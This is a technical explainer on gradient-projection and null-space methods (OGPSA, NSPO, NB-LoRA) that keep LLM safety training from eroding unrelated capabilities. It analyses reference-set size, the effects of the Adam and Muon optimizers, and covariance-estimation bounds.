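# How representative reference data must be for gradient-projection safety training to protect capabilities it does not sample

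## Safety training, forgetting and the role of a reference set

In safety training, developers teach an already capable large language model to refuse harmful requests and follow a policy. They first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts, arithmetic, programming and many minor skills. Then they adjust the same parameters, the model's internal numbers, on a much smaller collection of safety examples. Because old skills and new behaviour share those parameters, the adjustment can damage abilities unrelated to safety. Researchers call this loss of general ability the alignment tax.

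One family of remedies, gradient projection, removes from each safety update the part that would disturb existing abilities. Finding that part requires examples of those abilities. Nobody can list everything a language model can do, so developers use a reference set, often a few hundred examples of ordinary tasks such as mathematics, code and general instructions. Such a set exercises only a small fraction of the model's abilities. Geometry determines whether it also protects an unseen capability, meaning one that no example in the set exercises.

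### Gradients and three kinds of safety training

A model's loss on an example measures how poor its output is. For text, the loss is usually higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the correct next words. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Together, the entries form a vector in a space with one dimension per parameter, and this vector points in the direction of steepest increase in loss. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, scaled by a setting called the learning rate, written η.

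Nothing in this procedure protects old skills. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the gradient depends only on the current batch of examples, or on a short running average of recent ones.

Safety training comes in three main kinds, which differ in where the gradient comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers, such as refusals. Preference-based training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how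 OpenAI combined these ideas to train InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of answers, and finally used reinforcement learning against that reward model.

### The size of the alignment tax

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raised the possibility that aligned models are weaker than raw ones. Ouyang and colleagues then found that reinforcement learning lowered performance on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on pre-training text. In the experiments of *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), such losses grew as the reward rose.

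Supervised safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions and averaged 63.40% on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on examples with a short fixed thought and a flat refusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but reasoning accuracy fell to 32.49%. Training on examples with long chains of reasoning left accuracy at 56.31%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

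The other two kinds of training can also damage some abilities much more than others. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying DPO to Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score on IFEval, a test of obedience to explicit instructions, from 67.28 to 41.22, while its score on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA rose slightly. For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an established method, SafeRLHF, lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the MATH benchmark from 74.80 to 44.63. The same model lost less than a point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the thirty-point drop in mathematics, so good scores on a few benchmarks are weak evidence about untested abilities.

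Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found this across Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they attribute it to training on answers sampled from the model as it trains. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Neither group trained for safety, though. When Niu and colleagues used reinforcement learning for safety training without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, general ability fell markedly.

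Safety training does not always incur the tax. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that small models did much worse on standard language tests after the training, but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence on the tax measures several different things and does not justify assuming that some loss of utility is unavoidable. Losses can also have several causes. Projection addresses interference between gradients, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues also list badly calibrated refusals, poor data, optimizer settings and sensitive benchmarks.

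### Why researchers treat it as forgetting

Interference of this sort is the central problem of continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another with little or no access to earlier data. Such networks often lose the ability to perform earlier tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) measures it as backward transfer, which is accuracy on an old task at the end of all training minus accuracy on it just after the network learned it. A large negative value indicates forgetting, and a positive value means that later learning improved performance on the old task.

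Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits under five different scramblings of the pixels, one after another. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the first scrambling was 60.6%. A network of the same design that kept access to the data from all five reached 93.2%, so the first network's lower accuracy was not due to a lack of capacity.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to language models, treating pre-training as the old task and safety as the new one. The analogy is imperfect. In most continual-learning research, only the data change from task to task, but safety training often changes the objective too. A bigger problem is that there is no list of what a language model's old "task" includes. Shenfeld and colleagues call the set of prior tasks "vast or even unbounded" and consider it infeasible to measure a model's drift across it.

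Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method keeps a small memory of old examples and checks each new update against it. They wrote that the check is valid if the loss behaves linearly over a small step and the memory is representative of the past tasks. The second assumption was easy to grant in their experiments, which had 20 tasks and a memory with examples from each. It is harder to grant when a few hundred reference examples have to represent the capabilities of a general-purpose language model.

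### The first-order argument

Let θ stand for the parameters, L_ref for the loss on some reference data and g_ref for its gradient. For a small change Δθ, the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curved loss surface by its tangent plane, gives

L_ref(θ + Δθ) ≈ L_ref(θ) + ⟨g_ref, Δθ⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles). An ordinary safety step is Δθ = −η g_safe, where g_safe is the gradient of the safety loss, so to first order the reference loss changes by −η⟨g_ref, g_safe⟩. This change is an increase if the two gradients oppose each other and zero if they are orthogonal.

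Gradient projection makes the safety update orthogonal to the gradients of the reference losses. The developer computes these gradients on the reference set, and their linear combinations form the protected subspace. The developer then subtracts from the safety gradient g_safe its component in that subspace. If P⊥ denotes this operation, the update is −η P⊥g_safe, where η is the learning rate. To first order, this update does not change any reference loss whose gradient was used to construct the subspace.

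The projected step still lowers the safety loss, by about η‖P⊥g_safe‖² compared with η‖g_safe‖² for the plain step (double bars denote length). Farajtabar and colleagues proved that the projected step never points in a direction that increases the new task's loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues add that, among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, it lowers the safety loss fastest.

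### The residual of an unseen capability

Now take an unseen capability u, with its own loss and its own gradient g_u. The same expansion applies. After a projected step the loss of u changes by about −η⟨g_u, P⊥g_safe⟩. The vector P⊥g_safe has no component in the protected subspace, so any part of g_u inside that subspace contributes nothing to the inner product. What remains is

change in the loss of u ≈ −η⟨P⊥g_u, P⊥g_safe⟩,

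and, since an inner product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, the size of the change is at most η‖P⊥g_u‖‖P⊥g_safe‖.

The vector P⊥g_u is the residual of u, the part of its gradient outside the protected subspace. It does not depend directly on topic. If g_u is a linear combination of reference gradients, the residual is zero and u is protected to first order, even if nothing in the reference set resembles u. A reference set full of algebra could still leave much of the gradient for geometry unprotected, although both are mathematics. The bound describes the worst case, so a large residual does no harm at a step where the safety gradient left after projection is orthogonal to it.

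In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) reach a parallel result for whole training runs in an idealised regime where the network's output is linear in its parameters. In this regime, forgetting grows with the overlap between the directions used by the old and new tasks. Under projection, both sets of directions affect forgetting only through their components outside the protected subspace.

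Three dimensions are enough to see the formula at work. Let g_ref = (1, 0, 0), so that projection simply deletes the first coordinate, and let g_u = (1, 1, 0). The residual of u is (0, 1, 0). Here are two possible safety gradients, with a plus sign for a rise in loss, which is harm:

| Safety gradient | Reference loss, plain step | Loss of u, plain step | Loss of u, projected step |
|---|---|---|---|
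| (−2, −1, 1) | +2η | +3η | +η |
| (2, −1, 1) | −2η | −η | +η |

In the first row, projection reduces the harm to u from 3η to η. In the second, the plain step would have improved u by η, but the projected step worsens it by η. The two safety gradients differ only in the coordinate that projection deletes, so both have the same projected gradient, (0, −1, 1), and the projected steps harm u equally. The reference loss stays flat in both cases, so a developer watching it would not notice the harm.

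The second row illustrates a known drawback. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that confining training to orthogonal directions gives up the chance of further improvement on old tasks. A less restrictive rule projects only when the gradients conflict. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method uses this rule, and *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to safety training of reasoning models, with a gradient from reasoning problems as the reference. The rule would leave the safety gradient (2, −1, 1) unchanged, and u would keep its gain. But because the rule checks for conflict only with the reference gradient, it would also leave a safety gradient of (2, −3, 1) unchanged. The resulting step would lower the reference loss but raise the loss of u by η.

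### Where the approximation wears thin

All of this holds only for one small step. Farajtabar and colleagues found that their method performed worse at large learning rates, because longer steps leave the region where the first-order approximation is accurate. Sun, Liu and colleagues bound what the first-order argument omits by a sum of squared learning rates times squared update lengths, so the bound stays small only if the steps are small.

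Gradients also change as training updates the parameters. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed the protected subspace only once, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 1.50 after DPO on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. DPO without projection gave 1.57, and refreshing the subspace every five steps gave 3.35, about the level of the original model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning erodes safety, and argues that curvature can push later updates into sensitive directions even when the first updates are orthogonal to them. Safety training could erode a capability in the same way. A small residual therefore protects a capability well at each step but does not guarantee protection over a whole run.

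### Two questions for the evidence

In the three-dimensional example, adding reference examples reduces the residual of u only if their gradients add a new direction. A hundred more examples whose gradients are multiples of (1, 0, 0) would leave the residual unchanged, while a single example with gradient (0, 1, 0) would reduce it to zero. An example from an unrelated field with gradient (5, 2, 0) would work equally well, because together with g_ref it spans the same plane. The extra protection also reduces the first-order improvement in safety, which for the safety gradients in the table is 6η with no projection, 2η with one protected direction and η with two.

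Real gradients are noisier than this. Each example gives an imperfect estimate of the directions its domain relies on, so more examples from the same domain improve the estimate. The empirical questions are then how many examples it takes before the estimated subspace is accurate and more of the same kind stop helping, and which domains the examples must come from before the residuals of capabilities outside the set become small.

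## Two ways to build the protected subspace

The number of reference examples a developer needs depends on what the training method computes from them. Some methods compute gradients of the loss on the examples. Others record the examples' activations, the vectors of numbers that enter each layer of the network, and keep each layer's response to those vectors fixed.

Both approaches come from continual learning. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM; Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) and Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD; Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) work with gradients. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM; Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) instead takes its protected directions from each layer's activations. Adam-NSCL (Wang and colleagues, 2021) confines each update to the activation null space, the input directions that earlier tasks barely use. All four methods restrict updates to limit interference with earlier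 tasks, a principle that *Muon-OGD* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews. In safety training, OGPSA follows the gradient approach and NSPO the activation approach.

### OGPSA: one averaged gradient per domain

Sun, Zhang and colleagues proposed OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment). The developer prepares a small reference dataset for each domain to be protected. By default, 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with rated answers, represent helpfulness, and 200 from HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, represent truthfulness. The algorithm then runs as follows.

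1. At the start, and again every K steps, draw a small batch from each reference dataset and compute the gradient of the average loss on that batch. This gives one vector per domain.
2. Turn these vectors into perpendicular unit vectors by the Gram–Schmidt process. Scale the first gradient to length one. From each later gradient, subtract its components along the unit vectors found so far. If the remainder is shorter than a threshold δ, discard it. Otherwise scale it to length one and add it to the list.
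3. At every training step, subtract from the safety gradient its component along each unit vector in the list, and step against what is left.

For example, suppose the two domain gradients are (2, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0). The first scales to the unit vector (1, 0, 0). Subtracting three times that vector from the second gradient leaves (0, 4, 0), which scales to (0, 1, 0). Removing the components of a safety gradient (5, −2, 1) along these two unit vectors leaves (0, 0, 1).

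The threshold δ removes near-duplicates, but it applies to the length of the remainder, not its angle. It could therefore drop a domain with a very short gradient even if that gradient pointed in a new direction.

With two domains, the protected subspace has at most two dimensions, in a model with about seven billion parameters. Sun and colleagues refresh the subspace every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO. They train on 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, so they refresh it about 8 times in three passes of fine-tuning and about 16 times in one pass of DPO.

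Their formal proposition states that projection gives the steepest allowed descent. With g for the safety gradient, the best unit vector v orthogonal to all the reference gradients is

v* = −P⊥g / ‖P⊥g‖,

where P⊥ again removes the component in the protected subspace. The proof is short. An allowed v has no component in the protected subspace, so ⟨g, v⟩ = ⟨P⊥g, v⟩. That inner product cannot be lower than −‖P⊥g‖, and it reaches this value when v points directly against P⊥g. The result requires that P⊥g is not zero, since otherwise no allowed direction lowers the safety loss to first order.

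Sun and colleagues call this "a local first-order statement about the chosen reference losses" and warn against reading it as a guarantee for every downstream ability. The method also protects only the average loss over each reference domain, not the loss on individual examples. If a domain consists of two examples with gradients (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), their mean is (1, 0, 0), and projection leaves the second coordinate free. A step of (0, −η, 0) then lowers the loss on the first example by η and raises it on the second by η, while the average stays the same. A skill in the reference set can therefore get worse if other examples in its domain improve by the same amount.

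### NSPO: every direction the activations use

Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), which Niu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, works inside individual layers. Much of a language model consists of linear layers. Each linear layer takes one input vector x per token (a word or piece of a word) and multiplies it by a weight matrix W.

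Before training, Niu and colleagues run reference text through the original model and record each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. Their reference set is a random sample of 1,000 examples from a mixture of common sense, mathematics and code. The layer's outputs on this text are V = WK. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK = V,

so the layer's outputs on the reference text do not change.

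The same equation implies that the layer's output stays the same for every input in the span of the recorded ones. Any such input x is a weighted sum of the columns of K, so x = Kc for some list of weights c. Then Δx = ΔKc = 0, even if x comes from a task that no reference example resembles. For example, suppose a layer has three-dimensional inputs and the reference text produced only (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Every row of Δ must then have the form (0, 0, d), where d can differ between rows. The output for (4, −7, 0) therefore stays the same, although that input never occurred. The output for (0, 1, 2) can change, because each row of Δ adds 2d to the corresponding entry.

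NSPO finds the allowed changes using the square matrix KKᵀ, which has one row and one column per input dimension, however many tokens the reference text contains. KKᵀ has the same null space as Kᵀ, because if KKᵀz = 0, then ‖Kᵀz‖² = zᵀKKᵀz = 0. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular input directions. Each eigenvalue is the sum, over all reference tokens, of the squared component of the input in that direction, so a tiny eigenvalue means that the reference inputs have almost no component there. Eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice, so Niu and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.0005 as protected. The remaining eigenvectors form a matrix Û, and multiplying a layer's gradient on the right by ÛÛᵀ removes its action on the protected directions.

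NSPO computes a policy gradient from reinforcement learning and projects it in each layer. Llama Guard, a classifier of unsafe content, scores the answers, and training uses each score relative to the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. NSPO drops the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because that penalty would also pull the model back towards its old unsafe answers. Niu and colleagues prove that projection never increases the gradient's spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and that a small enough projected step does not worsen the safety objective.

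They also conclude that the update does not degrade general capabilities. The algebra supports this only for inputs in the span of K. For other inputs, the claim depends on whether the activations from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code cover those that other abilities use.

### NB-LoRA: the constraint inside the adapter

NSPO must project a gradient at every step. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou et al., 2026) avoids this by building the constraint into the form of the update. Fang, Tzou and colleagues wanted to teach new tasks to models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without erasing the reasoning. They did not study safety training, but the geometry is the same.

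Their starting point is LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning cheaply. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a correction ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. NB-LoRA replaces A with a product of two matrices:

ΔW = BCNᵀ.

The columns of N are perpendicular input directions along which the reference activations have almost no component. Fang and colleagues compute N once and freeze it, and training changes only B and C. An input x with no component along these directions satisfies Nᵀx = 0, so ΔWx = 0 whatever values B and C take. Training therefore cannot leave the permitted set. The adapter also has fewer trainable parameters than ordinary LoRA of the same rank, because C acts only on the null space instead of the full input space.

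The reference activations come from the model's own worked answers to reasoning problems. Following Adam-NSCL, Fang and colleagues protect the leading eigenvectors that account for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, which they call spectral energy, and assign the rest to N. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention layers take inputs with 2,048 dimensions. This criterion left 1,378 dimensions free in the first layer but only 393 in layer 30, where the other 1,655 were protected. By default, OGPSA protects two directions in the whole model.

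### What one more example adds

OGPSA averages gradients within each domain, so another example from an existing domain makes the estimate of that domain's mean gradient less noisy, and can shift it if the earlier examples were unrepresentative, but cannot add a dimension to the protected subspace. Only a new domain with a linearly independent gradient can do that. Ten thousand examples from two domains still give a subspace of at most two dimensions. Each refresh draws only a small batch, so a larger reference set increases the number of distinct examples available but not the number averaged at once.

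In NSPO, each token contributes a column to K, and each column can add a protected direction in every layer. In principle, 2,048 tokens, which a few long answers would supply, could protect every input direction of a layer with 2,048-dimensional inputs. Real activations overlap heavily, so the number of protected directions grows far more slowly. Each protected direction imposes one condition on the layer's weights for every output, so the weights of a layer with 2,000 outputs and 1,600 protected directions must satisfy 3.2 million conditions.

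| Change to the reference set | Effect in OGPSA | Effect in NSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Many more examples from the same domains | Less noisy averages, same maximum rank | More protected directions, up to the input dimension of each layer |
| One unusual example in an existing domain | A small shift in one average | Up to one new direction per token in each layer |
| A new domain with its own dataset | At most one new direction in the whole model | Up to one new direction per token in each layer |

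In activation-based methods, the effect of a larger sample also depends on the choice of cut-off. The published formula for NSPO sums over tokens without dividing by their number, so eigenvalues grow as the reference text gets longer, but the cut-off stays at 0.0005. A direction in which the average squared component is one hundred-millionth reaches the cut-off after 50,000 tokens. More text from the same source can therefore enlarge the protected subspace even if it contains nothing new. NB-LoRA's 99% rule avoids this because doubling every eigenvalue leaves their shares of the total unchanged.

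The two designs also differ in that NSPO protects layer inputs, while OGPSA protects loss gradients. For a single linear layer, the gradient of any loss is a sum over tokens of terms δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. NSPO's projection removes the protected part of x from each term. If the inputs of an unseen capability lie in the span of K at some layer, that capability's residual is zero there, whatever answer the task requires. The developer therefore needs only the reference text, without correct answers. Under OGPSA, matching inputs are not enough, because two tasks with identical inputs can have different δ and therefore very different loss gradients. Protecting the mean gradient of one may do little for the other.

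This broader protection restricts safety training more. A harmful request consists largely of ordinary words and grammar, so much of its activation probably lies in directions that ordinary reference text also uses, and NSPO blocks learning through those directions. If K spanned the whole input space, no update would remain. Niu and colleagues attribute the weaker safety they saw with larger reference samples to the smaller null space those samples leave. OGPSA removes only two directions out of billions, so it is unlikely to leave too little room for safety training, but it also blocks very few updates.

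A question such as "are 200 examples enough?" therefore means different things for different methods. For OGPSA, it means whether 200 examples give an accurate mean gradient, and whether a few such means can represent everything else the model does. For NSPO and NB-LoRA, it means whether the tokens in the sample cover the directions that other tasks use.

### What fails even with perfect data

Even with an ideal reference set, OGPSA would protect its reference losses only to first order. The next term in the expansion of the loss is ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes curvature. This term matters most when the model is already good at the reference tasks. At a minimum of a reference loss, the gradient is zero, so every direction passes the first-order test, but a step in a sharply curved direction still raises the loss. A gradient near zero also gives a poor estimate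 of direction, because sampling noise may be larger than the gradient.

A linear layer has no such curvature. If ΔK = 0, the layer's outputs on K stay the same however large Δ becomes. The whole network's outputs on the reference text also stay the same if every changed weight matrix satisfies this condition exactly and nothing else in the model changes. The earliest layer produces its old outputs, so the next layer receives its old inputs and produces its old outputs, and so on to the end. This is why NSPO can compute its projection once, while OGPSA has to keep refreshing its own.

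The argument fails for an unseen task if the task's inputs leave the span of K at even one layer. That layer's output can then change, so later layers receive inputs that the original model never produced and about which K contains no information. Small errors in early layers can accumulate in this way even on the reference text.

The methods allow some leakage because they discard small eigenvalues. NSPO's cut-off keeps the leak small. On the reference text, the combined change in a layer's outputs (the square root of the sum of squares over all tokens) is at most about 2.2% of the size of Δ, measured the same way. NB-LoRA's rule is looser, since the directions it leaves free may carry up to 1% of the energy. For example, if one reference token in a thousand belongs to a rare skill that uses its own direction, and those tokens have activations of typical length, that direction holds about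 0.1% of the energy. The rule could then leave it unprotected even though the skill is in the reference set.

The optimizer is a less obvious source of failure. The derivations for OGPSA and NSPO assume a plain gradient step, but Lu and colleagues note that developers commonly train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and divides each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size. This division can turn a projected gradient back towards a protected direction. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), which is orthogonal to it. If Adam divides the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 2, the step runs along (1, −0.5), whose inner product with (1, 1) is 0.5.

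*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small experiment that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 Adam steps on eight examples. The experiment protected the top 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions, meaning the input and output directions that the matrix amplifies most. When the gradient was projected before Adam, 69% of the total weight change still fell in protected directions, compared with 98% in unrestricted training. When the finished update was projected instead, none did. The loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.72 with the projected gradient and by 0.13 with the projected update. The 69% figure does not carry over to OGPSA, because the experiment protected nearly everything, so almost any disturbance would fall in a protected direction. A developer who uses Adam with OGPSA should still project the update that reaches the weights.

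Adam can also undermine methods that weaken a protected component without removing it entirely. In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that shrinking the gradient in some direction also shrinks Adam's estimate of the gradient's typical size there, so Adam takes larger steps in that direction. If a method removes a fraction α of the component, their simplified analysis predicts that the effective learning rate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α). For α = 0.5 the predicted factor is 2, and they measured 2.14. On a sequence of eight text domains with high overlap, four projection methods forgot almost as much as unprotected training, scoring 12.5 to 12.8 on their measure of forgetting compared with 13.2. They call their analysis diagnostic and do not claim an exact theorem about Adam. OGPSA and NSPO remove the protected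 component completely, so this mechanism has nothing to enlarge along a protected direction, and the mixing of coordinates is the greater concern for them.

*Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) explains that Adam's running average of gradients is harmless by itself as long as the projection stays fixed, because an average of vectors in a subspace remains in that subspace. But OGPSA changes its subspace at every refresh. Under Adam, the running average would still contain gradients projected with the old basis after a refresh, and these may have components in the new protected directions.

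Muon, a newer optimizer, can undo an update's orthogonality to a reference gradient. It treats the update for each layer as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values, the amounts by which it stretches different directions, to the same size. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 2) and (2, −1) are orthogonal, since 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0, but Muon turns the second into (1, −1), whose inner product with the first is −1. In Muon-OGD, Lu and colleagues therefore put the constraint inside the optimizer. They look for the update that lowers the new task's loss fastest among those that stay below a limit on the spectral norm and are orthogonal to every protected direction. This problem has no closed-form solution, so their algorithm adds a multiple of each protected matrix to the gradient, applies Muon's operation, checks how far the result is from orthogonal, and adjusts the multiples.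 It does this only once or twice per step, so the orthogonality is approximate. The proposition about the steepest allowed direction does not apply here, because it measures the length of a step with the Euclidean norm.

NSPO's constraint suits Muon better than Adam. Muon equalizes the singular values of the projected gradient, which does not change the input directions it acts on, so ΔK = 0 still holds if the projection stays fixed. Under Adam, ΔK = 0 generally does not hold, because Adam divides each entry of the matrix by a different number, which mixes the input directions. NB-LoRA works with either optimizer because both can change only B and C.

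## What estimation and sketching theory say about sample size

A developer estimates the protected subspace from a sample, the reference set. Statisticians have precise results on how such estimates improve with more data. The results differ for a single mean gradient, which OGPSA estimates in each domain, and for a subspace of many directions, which NSPO and NB-LoRA estimate in each layer. Work on sketching covers the additional error from compressing gradients that don't all fit in memory.

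### One averaged gradient

Let μ be the mean gradient over every example a reference domain could supply, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of individual gradients around μ. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and μ. If the developer averages the gradients of n independent examples, the expected squared distance between that average and μ is tr(Σ)/n.

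In a space with billions of dimensions, this error usually spreads over very many directions and is almost orthogonal to μ. The squared lengths then add, so the estimate ĝ has squared length of about ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n, and the expected squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and μ is roughly

cos² ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n).

Suppose that tr(Σ) = 100‖μ‖², so that the noise in one example's gradient has, on average, 100 times the squared length of the mean gradient. This ratio is illustrative and was not measured on a language model.

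| Examples averaged (n) | Squared cosine | Share of μ's length left unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 82% |
| 200 | 0.67 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 10% |

The squared cosine is also roughly the share of interference that projection removes. Without projection, a safety step changes the average reference loss in proportion to ⟨μ, g_safe⟩. Projecting out ĝ subtracts ⟨ĝ, g_safe⟩⟨ĝ, μ⟩/‖ĝ‖² from that inner product. If the noise in ĝ is nearly orthogonal to both μ and g_safe, the subtracted amount is about cos² times ⟨μ, g_safe⟩. With 200 examples, projection would therefore remove about two thirds of the first-order harm to the reference loss it is meant to protect.

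For OGPSA, n is the size of the batch that the algorithm draws at each refresh, which is smaller than the reference set. Drawing a new batch at the next refresh does not restore the lost accuracy, because each noisy projection fails to remove about the same fraction of the interference. Averaging the gradients of several batches before projecting would help, but it would require either more computation per refresh or slightly outdated gradients.

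Only the ratio tr(Σ)/‖μ‖² matters in the formula, which does not include the number of parameters. A developer can measure this ratio. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) calls it the noise scale and estimates it by comparing the lengths of gradients averaged over a small and a large batch. For example, if the average squared length is 11 for batches of 10 and 2 for batches of 100, then ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/10 = 11 and ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/100 = 2, which gives tr(Σ) = 100 and ‖μ‖² = 1. Single measurements are noisy and their ratio is biased, so the method averages both quantities over many steps before dividing.

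To reach a squared cosine of c, the developer needs a number of examples equal to about c/(1 − c) times the noise scale. At a noise scale of 100, that is 900 examples for 0.9 and 9,900 for 0.99. The noise scale is high where the mean gradient is short, so OGPSA may need the largest batches for the abilities the model has learned best.

### Effective rank and the error of a covariance matrix

NSPO and NB-LoRA estimate a matrix instead of a mean. Let x be a layer's input, drawn at random from the reference distribution, and let C be the average of xxᵀ over that distribution. The developer has only Ĉ, the average of xxᵀ over n draws. For NSPO, Ĉ is KKᵀ divided by the number of tokens. For any unit vector u, uᵀĈu estimates the average squared component of x along u, and the spectral norm ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest error in that estimate over all u.

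A standard bound makes this error proportional to √(d/n), where d is the dimension of the space and n is at least d. For a layer with 2,048-dimensional inputs, a useful estimate would then take several thousand independent draws. But most real data vary much more in some directions than in others, and the bound ignores this. The effective rank takes it into account:

r = tr(C)/‖C‖,

the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. For example, take ten eigenvalues of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 2. The matrix has rank 110, but its eigenvalues sum to 1,200, so its effective rank is only 12.

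Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, proved that for Gaussian data with mean zero the expected error is

E‖Ĉ − C‖ ≍ ‖C‖ · max(√(r/n), r/n),

where ≍ means that each side is at most a constant multiple of the other. The dimension has disappeared, so the result holds even in infinite-dimensional spaces. Because the formula is also a lower bound, no cleverer analysis of Ĉ could remove the dependence on r. The error rarely strays far from its mean. When r is at most n, it deviates by more than a constant times ‖C‖ · max(√(t/n), t/n) with probability at most e⁻ᵗ, for any t of at least 1.

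With 1,200 draws from the example spectrum, √(r/n) is 0.1, so the error is about 10, up to the constant. That is small compared with the eigenvalues of 100 but five times as large as the eigenvalues of 2. Reducing the error to 2 would take 30,000 draws. Error in the spectral norm is always relative to the largest eigenvalue, so a sample large enough for the dominant directions may provide little information about the weak ones.

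This comparison is somewhat too pessimistic because the noise is larger in some directions than in others. *Non-asymptotic upper bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA* (Reiss and Wahl, 2016) uses the fact that the error linking two directions with eigenvalues λ_j and λ_k has a mean square of at most a constant times λ_jλ_k/n. The noise therefore mixes two directions with small eigenvalues much less than its spectral norm suggests.

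Activations may not meet two of the theory's assumptions. The draws have to be independent, but tokens from the same answer share a topic and a style. The 200,000 vectors from a thousand 200-token answers therefore carry less information than 200,000 independent draws, perhaps far less. The upper bound also extends only to data with tails about as light as a Gaussian's. For heavier tails, Koltchinskii and Lounici quote a weaker bound that depends on the largest squared vector length in the sample, so a few extreme activations could dominate the estimate.

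### From the matrix to the subspace

An accurate matrix does not guarantee an accurate subspace. The usual measure of the difference between two subspaces of equal dimension is the largest principal angle Θ, the greatest angle that any vector in one makes with the other. The longest residual that a unit vector in the true subspace can have outside the estimated subspace is sin Θ.

Chandler Davis and William Kahan bounded such angles in 1970. Their theorem requires a gap between true eigenvalues and sample eigenvalues, which depends on the sample. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replaced it with a condition on the true eigenvalues alone. For the subspace of the d leading eigenvectors, *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the result in its simplest form:

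sin Θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λ_d − λ_{d+1}).

The denominator is the drop from the last eigenvalue the developer keeps to the first one discarded. In the example spectrum, keeping ten directions gives a drop of 98. With a matrix error of 10, the sine is at most 0.20, an angle of about 12 degrees. Keeping twenty directions gives a drop of zero, because the twentieth and twenty-first eigenvalues are both 2, and the bound provides no guarantee.

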